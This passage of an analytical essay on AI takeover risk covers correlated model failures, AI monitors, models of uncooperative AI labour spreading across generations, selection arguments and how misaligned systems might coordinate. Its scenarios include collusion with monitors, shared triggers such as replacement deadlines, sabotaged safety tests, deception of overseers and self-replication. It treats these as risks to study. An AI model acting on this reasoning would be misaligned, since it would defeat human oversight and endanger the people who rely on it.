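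Threats are also hard to copy. Suppose the side with 1% threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The side with 99% can't credibly make the same threat, because carrying it out would destroy what that side wants to protect. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem was. He worried less about reckless actors who use dangerous technology for ordinary gain, since killing everyone on purpose seemed much easier than doing it by accident.

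Human values are also hard and slow to specify. Two systems whose goals fit into a formula could agree on a compromise between the formulas, while people would have to argue, vote and set up institutions. This doesn't show that misaligned systems would cooperate this way. Christiano thought people could coordinate reasonably well when they only wanted flexible influence.

Wei Dai expanded on the problem of slow and unclear values in the discussion under the post. If you play chess against a superhuman AI, you may see that it is gaining the better position but be unable to stop it unless you let an AI of your own choose all your moves. In the same way, an aligned AI that leaves long-term planning to its users could lose to a misaligned AI that plans for itself. Christiano replied that users who understand this would want their AI to gather whatever resources its rivals find useful and ask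 later how to use them. That seems right for money and computers, but it helps less with a resource whose value only a superhuman planner can see. People would then have to trust the planner, which they can do safely only if they have solved the alignment problem.

People also care about things other than influence over the distant future. Suppose they hold 99% of all resources and devote a tenth of that to gaining such influence, while an AI devotes its entire 1%. People are then using 9.9% of all resources against the AI's 1%, and the AI's share of the influence rises to about 9%. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage and thought a majority could take back part of it, for example by taxing savings.

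The remaining exceptions have less to do with an AI takeover. Values drift from one generation to the next, institutions sometimes pursue goals that none of their members chose, and influence over simulated civilisations might follow unfamiliar rules. Christiano gave all three less weight than AI alignment.

One reader thought the argument left out the most obvious danger, which is that the side with 1% might eliminate the side with 99%. If the AI had hidden its existence, people wouldn't know they had an opponent, so they could hardly copy its strategy by launching a surprise attack of their own.

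Christiano concluded that his assumption was not really true but was a good enough approximation to start from. A reviewer found his post persuasive evidence that the assumption was mostly false. The reviewer has the better case as long as alignment remains unsolved, because the exception Christiano ranked highest then applies.

### Ten developers

How likely misaligned systems are to reach a large share depends on whether developers fail separately or together. Imagine ten developers with equal AI power. Each has a 20% chance of ending up with misaligned systems, so on average s is 20%. If they fail independently, the chance that at least m of the ten are misaligned is the sum, over every number j from m to 10, of

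C(10, j) × 0.2^j × 0.8^(10−j),

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j developers out of ten. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 20% for every m.

| Misaligned developers needed for a takeover | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 20% |
| 2 | 62% | 20% |
| 3 | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 12% | 20% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% |

These are the chances that the precondition for a takeover holds, not that a takeover happens. If misaligned systems need at least half of the power, the precondition is six times as likely when all developers use the same methods as when they fail independently. If misaligned systems from a single developer are enough, shared methods cut the chance from 89% to 20%. In this example, shared methods lower the chance if misaligned systems from three or fewer developers would be enough, and raise it if four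 or more are needed.

The share of AI systems that would have to be misaligned for a takeover to succeed depends largely on the balance between attack and defence. When attack is easy, a small share can be enough, and every extra independent developer adds another chance that someone builds misaligned systems. Misaligned systems need a large share when defence is strong, and developers with aligned systems can then contain a few misaligned ones, provided that developers' methods differ enough for some of them to produce aligned systems.

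Partial correlation gives results in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all ten systems are aligned or misaligned together, and that otherwise each is misaligned independently of the others. The chance that at least half are misaligned is then about 12%, and the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 55%.

Concentrated power has a similar effect to shared methods. If one developer holds 60% of AI power, misaligned systems hold at least half of it if and only if that developer's systems are misaligned. The chance of that is 20%, however much the other nine developers' methods differ.

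Shared methods could also lower the 20% risk of failure, because every safety researcher could work on the same kind of system. If a takeover needs half of the power, a shared method would have to reduce that risk to about 3% to be as safe as ten independent developers at 20% each. That is a large reduction, though not an absurd one to expect if the alternative is ten teams that each do the job badly.

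### Whether current models fail alike

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, with similar methods, so their failures are likely to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap in the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

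Some wrong answers tempt everyone, so models should agree on mistakes more often than if they chose at random. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. On the second set, agreement was about seven percentage points higher for models from the same company and eight points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

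Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. If two models agree 70% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.4. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers and found that κ rose with ability. Harder questions increased κ only slightly, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. Their preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not make models much more diverse.

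AI models' forecasting errors show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events. Using these figures in the ten-developer example would be a mistake, because forecasters' errors correlate even when the forecasters have nothing in common but the events. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data.

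*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four model families differed in which of the world's scripts they had learned well, but agreed closely on which features of writing systems they misjudged. The study attributes this agreement to the web text they were all trained on.

Not every test finds much overlap. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they might if they lacked the same piece of knowledge. Across 24 models, little of this grouping remained after accounting for overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters. Ali didn't measure whether models pick the same wrong answer, so this doesn't contradict the other results, but it does suggest that an apparent pattern in errors can have a trivial cause.

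Models can also pick up traits from each other. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a model to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase texts, and trained a second model on the paraphrases. The second model's preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the texts had nothing to do with the animal or expressed dislike of it. A developer who read the training data would not have noticed anything. In earlier experiments they cite, models also passed on misaligned behaviour through other kinds of data. How far traits could spread between companies this way depends on whether the effect occurs between models with different origins.

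This is good evidence that the ten developers' models are not independent of each other, but weak evidence that they share goals, since two models can make the same mistake about Mongolian script and still behave differently when they get a chance to seize power. To find out, researchers would have to test many companies' models for the same kind of misaligned behaviour and check whether their failures are correlated.

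### Aligned systems as police

People who otherwise disagree about AI often share the hope that aligned systems will keep misaligned ones in check. The researcher Yann LeCun expects good AI to stop bad AI. Christiano, who worries much more about takeover, said in his 2023 talk that positive stories about AI also include this step. He doesn't think a single misbehaving system is generally a problem in a world full of AI, since many others would oppose it or alert humans.

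But people may be unable to tell aligned systems from misaligned ones, because misaligned systems have reason to behave well while they are too weak to take over. A bank choosing an AI guard might have ten candidates with the same spotless record, even if some are misaligned.

A bank could use five AI guards and let any of them raise the alarm. If each has a 20% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others, the chance that all five are misaligned is about 0.03%. If they all come from the same training and fail together, that chance rises to 20%. The bank would also have to deal with false alarms, since a misaligned guard could accuse honest systems.

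Another answer is to look for evidence before the stakes are high. Christiano thinks that if these problems are real, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance. How people respond to that evidence also matters. If a system wrecks a server and its developers train it not to do that again, it might learn not to misbehave, or it might learn to avoid getting caught. Christiano considers it unclear which it would learn. Punishing every small offence could leave only systems that wait for a big opportunity.

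Keeping systems aligned may also make them slower or less capable, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. If only overall strength matters, aligned systems can make up for a moderate tax with numbers. With 80% of the power and three quarters of the effectiveness, they have a strength of 60 against the attacker's 20, which raises the attacker's chance from 20% to 25% in the simple formula. Numbers help much less when speed decides the outcome. If an attack takes two hours and defenders need a day to get permission to respond, adding more defenders hardly helps. Owners could give some permissions in advance, within the legal limits on defenders.

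Misaligned systems could also deceive the aligned systems that monitor them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, from their own knowledge alone, whether other models' answers were right. The judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor may therefore miss faults that it shares with the system it monitors.

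Developers can choose guards that differ from the systems they watch. They can also have the guards check plain facts, such as whether a program contacted a server its task didn't require, which takes less judgement than deciding whether an argument is honest. But if the most capable models keep growing more alike, developers may have to choose between a guard that is different and one that is capable enough to interpret the behaviour it monitors.

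### One winner or many

The share matters only while power remains divided. If one system defeats all the others, s becomes either 0 or 1. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, examines when that would happen among powerful AI systems that seek power.

In their simplest model, the leading system attacks as soon as it can, and the next system tries to finish its defences first. The leader needs an attack time A. The follower starts later by a lag L and then needs a defence time D. The leader wins if

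A < L + D.

Both systems take the same time to grow to the point where they can fight, so that time doesn't affect which one wins. The follower's lag gives the leader an advantage, so the follower will lose even if it prepares defences as fast as the leader prepares attacks.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through cases where the lag, the attack time and the defence time are uncertain and follow bell curves. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack 6 days and a defence 3 days, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence 3, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. Doubling that lag to 30 days, with the same spreads, would raise the chance to about 75%, so a small change in the lag can completely change the result. With a lag of three months and a defence that takes a week, any attack shorter than about 97 days would leave a single winner.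 The American companies are usually only a few months apart, but nobody knows how long such an attack would take.

More rivals make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to beat all of them. A leader with an independent 90% chance of beating each of nine rivals has only a 39% chance of beating them all. Each system also faces more possible attackers, which makes defence more attractive. Uncertainty adds to this effect, because a system that can't tell whether it is ahead might be attacked while it prepares its own attack.

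The model simplifies by treating a completed defence as permanent and assuming that systems fight once and don't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend leaving out bargaining by arguing that a leader could take concessions and attack later anyway. They also think a conflict between AI and humanity would look more like a conventional war, which other models fit better.

Many AI systems may be safer than one. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single system takes control, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many systems, about a tenth of them are aligned, and people could survive by allying with them, much as small states gain influence through coalitions. The main risk is a long war between the systems in which people are the civilian casualties.

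This argument assumes that failures are independent. If all developers use the same methods, the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, and having many gives people no better odds than having one. The argument also depends on the division of power lasting. If the systems eventually fight until one side has everything, a tenth of the power gives people about a 10% chance in the simple formula, the same as with a single winner. People gain from having many systems only if the defences hold or the systems find a settlement that each side prefers to fighting.

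Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that adding developers also makes it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems at all, and harder to find and disable the dangerous ones. They are more confident about automatic tools that find and repair security flaws, because these would shorten the defence time and make it harder for a misaligned system to take power from people.

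## How the share of misaligned systems could grow or shrink

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so the misaligned share can change from one generation to the next, unlike in the ten-developer example, where it is fixed once the systems exist. If a coding agent quietly weakens a safety test, the next model is more likely to have the fault that the test would have caught, and that model may help train the one after it. But aligned systems can find such faults and help people remove them. Whether a small misaligned share stays small depends on which effect is stronger.

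### How much AI research AI does

AI systems can pass faults on to new systems only to the extent that they help build them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The figure needs an outside check because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind it.

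EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, starts from a lower figure in its 2026 model of whether people can keep control of AI development. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them 50% more productive, but METR has found that developers overstate such gains. EleutherAI therefore assumes a 20% speed-up, and admits that the size of the discount is a guess. On that assumption, AI labour is worth a fifth of human labour, or about 17% of the combined total.

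The two figures measure different things, since an AI can lead a project that people would have finished almost as fast without it. But even if 26% were the AI's share of all labour, AI labour would catch up with human labour only a few months sooner. If AI labour doubles every five months, as EleutherAI assumes, catching up takes about a year from a 17% share and seven or eight months from a 26% share.

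### Two pools of labour

The model, written mainly by David Johnston, divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour makes this harder. Each tends to produce successors of its own kind. The model sorts labour by task rather than by system, so an AI that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks adds mostly to the cooperative pool. Human labour also builds AI, but it stays constant while AI labour grows.

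Some cooperative AI labour becomes uncooperative by accident. For example, a team that rewards an AI system for passing tests might teach it to fake the results. The model leaves out accidental shifts in the other direction because carelessness seldom makes a system more cooperative. People and cooperative AI also look for misbehaviour and fix what they find, while uncooperative AI tries to avoid detection.

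Written with simpler symbols, and with one leakage rate for people and AI, as in the central estimate, the equation for the uncooperative share u is

u′ = γ × (N/F − u),

where the new uncooperative labour N is

N = (1 − f) × [k × (1 − u + h) + r × u].

- u′ is how fast the share changes. The model measures this against the growth of AI labour, with one unit for each 2.7-fold increase, and not against the calendar.
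- F is all new labour. If uncooperative labour makes up more of the new labour than of the existing labour, N/F is larger than u and the share rises.
- γ is how fast new systems replace old ones. Its central value is 1.75, which assumes a major model release about every six months.
- k is the leakage rate, 6.2% in the central run. It applies to cooperative AI labour, 1 − u, and to human labour, h, which starts at five times AI labour and shrinks in comparison as AI labour grows.
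- r is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. The central value of 1 gives neither side an advantage.
- f is the fraction of misbehaviour that people and cooperative AI have both found and fixed, so 1 − f is what gets through.

The fraction f changes during the run:

f = φ × m/(m + e).

Here m is the stock of misbehaviour that monitoring covers, e is the stock that escapes it, and φ is the fraction of covered misbehaviour that developers have fixed. At the start, monitoring covers half of all misbehaviour and developers have fixed 56% of that half, so f is 28%. The stock e grows when uncooperative AI works on evasion, and also when AI work becomes larger and more complicated, because a research project run by a thousand agents is harder to check than an assistant's answer to one question.

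At the start, u is 5% and h is 5. Leakage contributes 0.062 × 5.95, or about 0.37, and reproduction only 0.05, so accidents produce almost nine tenths of new uncooperative labour. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language guide to the model, makes the same point about today's misbehaviour. As human labour shrinks relative to AI labour, reproduction becomes the larger source. When u is 25% and human labour is negligible, leakage contributes about 0.05 and reproduction 0.25. By then f has dropped to about 19%, because more labour goes into evasion and less into monitoring.

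### What the model predicts

In the central run, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and AI labour matches human labour after about a year. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years after that point, passes 20% more than five years after it, and levels off near 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk but calls that line somewhat arbitrary. The dates assume that AI labour keeps doubling every five months. Nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour, so there is no single handover that developers could prepare for.

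Fairly small changes lead to very different results:

| Change to the central run | Where the uncooperative share ends up |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half the leakage | About 10% or less |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces about 30% less well | About 10% or less |
| Three times as much monitoring | About 10% or less |
| Repairs six times as fast | About 10% or less |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces 4% better | 100% |
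| Leakage of 9% instead of 6.2% | 100% |

The last two rows come from solving the equations with those values. EleutherAI also finds that the uncooperative pool takes over completely if repairs are slower than in the central run. Much easier evasion also moves the outcome in that direction, but has less effect than leakage or reproduction.

Halving the leakage cuts the final share of misaligned systems by more than half because the effects compound. Fewer uncooperative systems means less evasion, so monitoring covers more and developers can remove more of the misaligned systems that remain. Increases in leakage also compound, which raises the share.

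Developers can only repair the problems they have found, which limits how much faster repairs can help. Across successive Anthropic models, the rate at which audits find known kinds of misbehaviour currently halves about every four months. Repairs six times as fast would halve it every three weeks, but even extremely fast repairs leave the uncooperative share at about 8%. Better monitoring would let repairs reduce the share further. A lower starting share or more careful human developers would not change the share at the end of the run, because human labour becomes too small a part of the total.

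Slowing AI progress helps only if repairs slow down less than the growth of AI labour. If AI labour grows half as fast and all the other work slows down equally, the share follows the same path over twice the time. The model's repair rate is the time AI labour takes to double, divided by the time known misbehaviour takes to halve. If AI labour took ten months to double instead of five and repairs continued at the same pace, the repair rate would double. The same condition applied in the race between takeover and alignment research, where a slowdown helped only if it slowed progress towards takeover more than it slowed alignment research.

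EleutherAI also ran the model with many random combinations of plausible values, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. The misbehaviour that developers can see gives them some evidence of whether the share will stay that low. When AI labour equals human labour, seeing no more misbehaviour than today raises the chance of staying below 10% to 60%, and seeing more lowers it to 29%. When AI labour is five times human labour, the corresponding chances are 79% and 22%. But little visible misbehaviour can't prove that the share will stay below 10%, because for every run in which it does, there is another in which it doesn't and visible misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the first run's indefinitely.

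### How well founded the numbers are

The 5% starting share is based on measured rates of misbehaviour and a rough guess at how much goes undetected. OpenAI's monitors detected deception in 4.8% of cases for o3 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2. In its audits, Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but in less than 1% of more realistic ones. EleutherAI chose 2.5% as the detected rate and doubled it, assuming that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour. The true catch rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and that uncertainty alone would put the starting share between 2.8% and 8.3%.

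Nobody has measured leakage directly. EleutherAI calculated the 6.2% by assuming that today's share is stable, with leakage and repair in balance. There is even less evidence for the value of relative reproduction. One reason given for setting it to 1 is the strategy-stealing assumption, but that assumption probably fails in important ways while alignment is unsolved, which would favour a value above 1. But uncooperative systems also have to work in secret and get less help from people, which would favour a value below 1. An error of 4% in this number would turn a plateau at 25% into complete dominance, so the sensitivity to it deserves more attention than the plateau.

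The model's most questionable assumption is that all misbehaviour is self-propagating. An agent that lies about having run a test has misbehaved, but the lie usually doesn't affect the next model. EleutherAI acknowledges that most misbehaviour today spreads poorly but expects this to change, and the model's alarming central result depends on that change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5%, well inside the safe range.

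The simulation also keeps the rates of leakage, reproduction and repair constant, but in reality they would vary. For example, a new way for bad behaviour to spread might work for a few months until developers block it. This variation raises the risk because a bad period can let the uncooperative share grow too large to bring back down, and a good period adds little safety to make up for that. When EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction fluctuate, the proportion of runs in which the uncooperative share stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and how extreme the fluctuations were.

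Leakage could also jump. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a model called Agent-3 has faults but isn't working against its developers, while its successor, Agent-4, is. EleutherAI represents this as a leakage rate of 90%. Monitoring and repair would then have to become 30 times as productive just to keep the uncooperative share slightly above 10%. A slow rise in leakage may go unnoticed, but a sudden jump is easier to notice because the new systems misbehave before they have had time to develop better ways of hiding it.

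The model becomes unreliable when the uncooperative share is large. Uncooperative systems might then attack the cooperative ones instead of just hiding from them, and the cooperative systems might run out of capacity for repairs. Developers who saw the problem might also stop expanding AI and put everything into fixing it. Even if every system were uncooperative, that would not by itself be a takeover, since people might still be able to shut the systems down.

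"Uncooperative" also means something different from "influence-seeking". EleutherAI defines it as behaviour that later, more mature audits would flag. This includes plenty of cheating by systems that aren't seeking power. It might miss an influence-seeking system that behaves well until it has a good opportunity, unless the audits can detect that it is waiting for one. The model also covers only the labour that builds AI, whereas the misaligned share covers all AI power, including the systems that run banks and power stations. For these reasons, 25% can illustrate the misaligned share but is not an estimate of it.

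Anthropic's published reports give some support to the prediction that, if monitoring keeps improving, newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same old models. Misbehaviour scores tend to rise when the company audits a model again with newer tools. But more false alarms would also raise the scores, and the AI judges that assign the scores changed between reports. The model behind this prediction leaves out false alarms, so it also leaves out the drawbacks of "repairing" systems that had nothing wrong with them.

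### Whether selection favours selfish systems

This model depends heavily on how well uncooperative systems reproduce. Hendrycks (2023) addressed this earlier in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where he argued that competition will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system's traits spread, whether or not the system intends it, so a cuckoo chick counts as selfish.

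Natural selection doesn't need genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it needs three things, and Hendrycks thinks AI will have them all:

- variation, because companies and armies will want different systems for different jobs;
- retention, because developers build new systems from the code, data and methods of old ones;
- differences in fitness, because people copy some systems more than others.

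Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first one has, plus illegal ones it can hide. If those extra options are sometimes profitable, the second company grows faster and others copy its system, even if no one wants a selfish AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a case even closer to the feedback in AI research, in which AI systems help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand, so people get the better product they wanted but lose some control over it.

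Even a small advantage can make a selfish variant common over many generations. Suppose the variant makes up a share u of the population and spreads 10% faster than the rest in each generation. Its odds, u/(1 − u), then grow by a factor of 1.1 each time. Going from 1% of the population to half takes ln(99)/ln(1.1), or about 48 generations. That is 24 years with two generations a year, but only eleven months if AI systems produce a new generation every week. The 10% is made up, and the calculation assumes that nobody tries to remove the selfish variant.

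In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object to leaving those people out. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many gentle and obedient animals. They argue that selfishness is typical of blind selection, whereas AI developers choose which models to copy and will try to get rid of those that deceive people or grab power. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection. They also point out that engineers redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from each other, which makes AI development less like evolution in the wild.

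In EleutherAI's model, the fraction f represents breeding. With f at 28% and equal reproduction, uncooperative labour already has a 28% disadvantage, but its share still grows in the central run because leakage keeps adding to it and f declines. Both sides could therefore be right about the direction of the effect they describe. The outcome depends on how well developers can observe the traits of the systems they breed.

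Developers' limited ability to detect faults also affects which faults remain. Suppose half of all faults are easy to detect and half are hard, and developers remove 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. After one generation, nine out of ten remaining faults are hard to detect. Copying between companies could make this worse, because a hidden fault in a popular training method would spread to every company that adopts it.

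Hendrycks expects selfish systems to deceive the people who select them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, because a system that hides its selfishness in order to survive must already be selfish. The objection is fair if deception is meant to explain where selfishness comes from. But leakage can produce the first selfish systems by accident, so deception only has to explain how they survive. Boudry and Friederich don't rule out a catastrophe caused by deceptive AI, but they would call it natural selection only if selfishness had built up gradually over many generations. This distinction matters more for biology than for assessing the harm to people.

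The dispute continued in the journal PNAS in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge (as reported by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research). Boudry answered that today's systems are still fully domesticated. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three responded that controlled breeding can go wrong too, because developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures.

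In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry concedes that breeding AI systems without understanding how they work carries some risk, but replies that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because a dangerous dog harms a few people and its owner soon finds out. If an AI system fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, and the system may perform a billion tasks once people start using it.

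Boudry also denies that current language models deceive anyone for their own benefit. A gene has "interests" in the sense that its future numbers depend on what it does, but the future numbers of a chatbot don't depend on whether it fools its user. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems trying to survive. This is a good reason to doubt that today's models have an instinct for self-preservation, but a weaker reason to think that faults won't spread. If cheating raises a model's test score and developers reuse the procedure that trained it, the tendency to cheat spreads with the procedure, even if no system is trying to survive.

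Readers of Boudry's essay pointed to AI agents that pursue goals for longer and longer periods, and to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack shows that agents can act against people's wishes without any evolved drive. Hendrycks's argument depends on such agents leaving more successors, which the attack doesn't show. OpenAI has a strong reason to train the next generation not to repeat the attack.

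### Evidence that traits can spread

The paraphrasing experiment by Gisler and colleagues showed that a trait can pass from one model to another through training data. This can happen even when the data is only numbers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes showed a preference for cats too, even answering with cat puns. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a small Qwen model, and that Schrodi and colleagues found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

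Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, so a trait could pass from one generation to the next. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes this transfer to LoRA, a method of further training that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. If that explanation is right, the transfer could be much weaker when developers train all of a model's parameters.

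A fondness for cats is also very different from a tendency to sabotage oversight. The model in these experiments did not try to influence its successor, since researchers chose the trait, generated the data and did the training. The results show that a channel exists, but they don't give a value for r. To estimate r, researchers would need to know how often a fault in one generation produces the same fault in the next under real working conditions, after filtering and repair. EleutherAI proposes measuring this for every known channel, much as epidemiologists estimate how many people each patient infects. It also suggests using older, better-tested models to build new ones, which would give developers more time to find a fault before it spreads.

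Systems could also spread by copying themselves. EleutherAI cites RepliBench, a 2025 evaluation by AISI, as evidence that frontier models could not yet replicate on their own in the wild. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and a 2026 experiment in which they broke into other computers to copy themselves. These findings are compatible because copying a program to a poorly defended machine in a test is easier than paying for computers and avoiding removal for months. But hacking ability has improved so fast that a negative result from 2025 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

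Boudry and his critics agree that if AI systems copied themselves with small variations and nobody controlled which copies survived, selection would be blind, and the reassuring comparison with dogs would no longer apply. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks people would need domesticated AI to hunt down any that escaped. Müller and colleagues' original paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, proposes controlling replication and changing selection so that deception is no longer an advantage.

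Regulators would need to know when to apply such controls. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the line between breeding under human control and open competition is hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. They want regulators to assess the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. A model might be harmless when a developer approves every new version but dangerous when it can rent servers, modify its own code and start new copies without approval.

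## Whether misaligned systems would act together

The misaligned share adds up the power of all misaligned systems as if they were on one side, but they may disagree with each other as much as with people. For example, one system might want to maximise a shipping company's profits and another to keep a news site's readers clicking. To take over together, they would have to find each other, agree when to move and settle who gets what afterwards. Either might do better by telling people what the other is planning.

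Misaligned systems can therefore hold a large share of AI power and still be unlikely to take over if they don't act together. Suppose ten misaligned systems with unrelated goals each hold 4% of all AI power, and mostly aligned systems hold the other 60%. In the general contest formula with λ = 1 and k = 2, the ten have a 31% chance of success if they all act together. The chance is 10% if five act together and the other five stay neutral, and 0.4% if one acts alone. These numbers, like those in the other examples here, only illustrate the mechanism.

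### A threshold model

A system that would never start a takeover attempt might still join one that is going well. In a threshold model, each system has a joining threshold, which is the number of others that must already be acting before it joins. This is separate from the takeover threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used such a model in 1978 to explain riots, where a few people will throw the first stone and others join only once a crowd is already throwing stones.

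Let F(x) be the number of systems whose joining threshold is x or lower. If x systems are acting now, F(x) systems will be acting in the next step, and the cascade stops when F(x) = x.

Suppose the ten systems have joining thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first system acts on its own, the second joins because one system is acting, the third joins because two are, and eventually all ten act. If the first system's threshold were 1 instead of 0, none of the ten would act, because each would be waiting for at least one other to act first. Yet the average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

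| Joining thresholds | Systems that end up acting | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 31% |
| First system raised from 0 to 1 | 0 | No attempt |
| Second system raised from 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Sixth system raised from 5 to 6 | 5 | 10% |

No system attacks in the second row, but two systems now have a threshold of 1. If either of them acts by accident, the other joins and the rest follow. People watching ten inactive systems couldn't tell whether none of them would ever attack or whether a single malfunction would lead all ten to attack.

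The outcome also depends on what the systems can detect. If each system detects only half of the others that are acting, rounded down, the cascade in the first row stops after one system, because the second system detects none. The model leaves out how long each step takes, which also matters. People would have nine days to respond between the first system's move and the tenth's if each step took a day, but only nine seconds if each step took a second.

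### Why systems might move together

Carlsmith writes that AI systems might be motivated to coordinate because they share long-term goals, or because each expects a deal to serve its own goals.

Copies of the same model are the most likely to share goals. If a developer runs a million copies of one misaligned model, a large part of the misaligned share may depend on a single set of goals. But each copy could instead want power for itself. Carlsmith compares such copies to clones of a psychopathic egoist, who would be rivals rather than friends.

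Copies also tend to reason alike. If one copy works out that Tuesday night's maintenance is the best time to act, other copies with the same information may reach the same conclusion without exchanging a message. In Carlsmith's terms, systems can coordinate just by anticipating each other. For example, an AI monitor might recognise that another AI is seeking power and approve its actions anyway. Copies would probably also have similar thresholds for joining. If all ten systems have a threshold of 3, no others join when only one or two act, but the remaining seven join once three have acted.

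A shared trigger could get those three to act at the same moment. A war or another shock, as in Christiano's story, could do this because every system can observe it. An announcement might work just as well. If a developer said it would replace all its models on 1 March, each model would know that the others faced the same deadline. If misalignment were correlated across developers, more systems would be ready to respond.

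Systems with different goals could still make a deal. Suppose two systems each value control of the future at 1 and being switched off at 0. If people are about to switch both of them off, both would gain by overpowering people together and then tossing a coin for control, because a half chance of control is better than none. They would gain nothing only if each disliked the other's victory at least as much as it valued its own.

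### Why they might not

People can change that calculation by offering an alternative. If a system that exposes the plot can keep running under conditions it values at 0.6, informing is worth more than the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 on average. Whether it informs also depends on how it weighs a sure gain against a gamble.

A secret plot gets riskier as it grows. If each of ten members independently has a 10% chance of informing, the chance that nobody does is 35%, and with twenty members it is 12%. Copies of an AI system that all made the same decision would keep the secret 90% of the time, however many there were.

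A deal also requires promises that the systems can trust. After a victory, the stronger partner could take everything, and no court would stop it. The weaker partner can foresee this and might refuse to help. Systems might solve this problem by inspecting each other's code, or by handing control to a new system that they design together. But people can't yet reliably read a model's goals from its parameters, so this would probably take more capable systems than today's.

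People's promises have the same weakness. A reward for reporting a plot works only if the system expects to get it, and people who learn that a model was invited to join a plot may want to switch it off to be safe. Paying for reports could also encourage false ones.

People can make misaligned systems distrust each other. If testers regularly pose as misaligned systems and invite others to conspire, a system that receives an invitation can't be sure who sent it. If nine in ten invitations come from testers, a system that accepts one will usually be caught. This works less well against systems that can tell a test from a real invitation.

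### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

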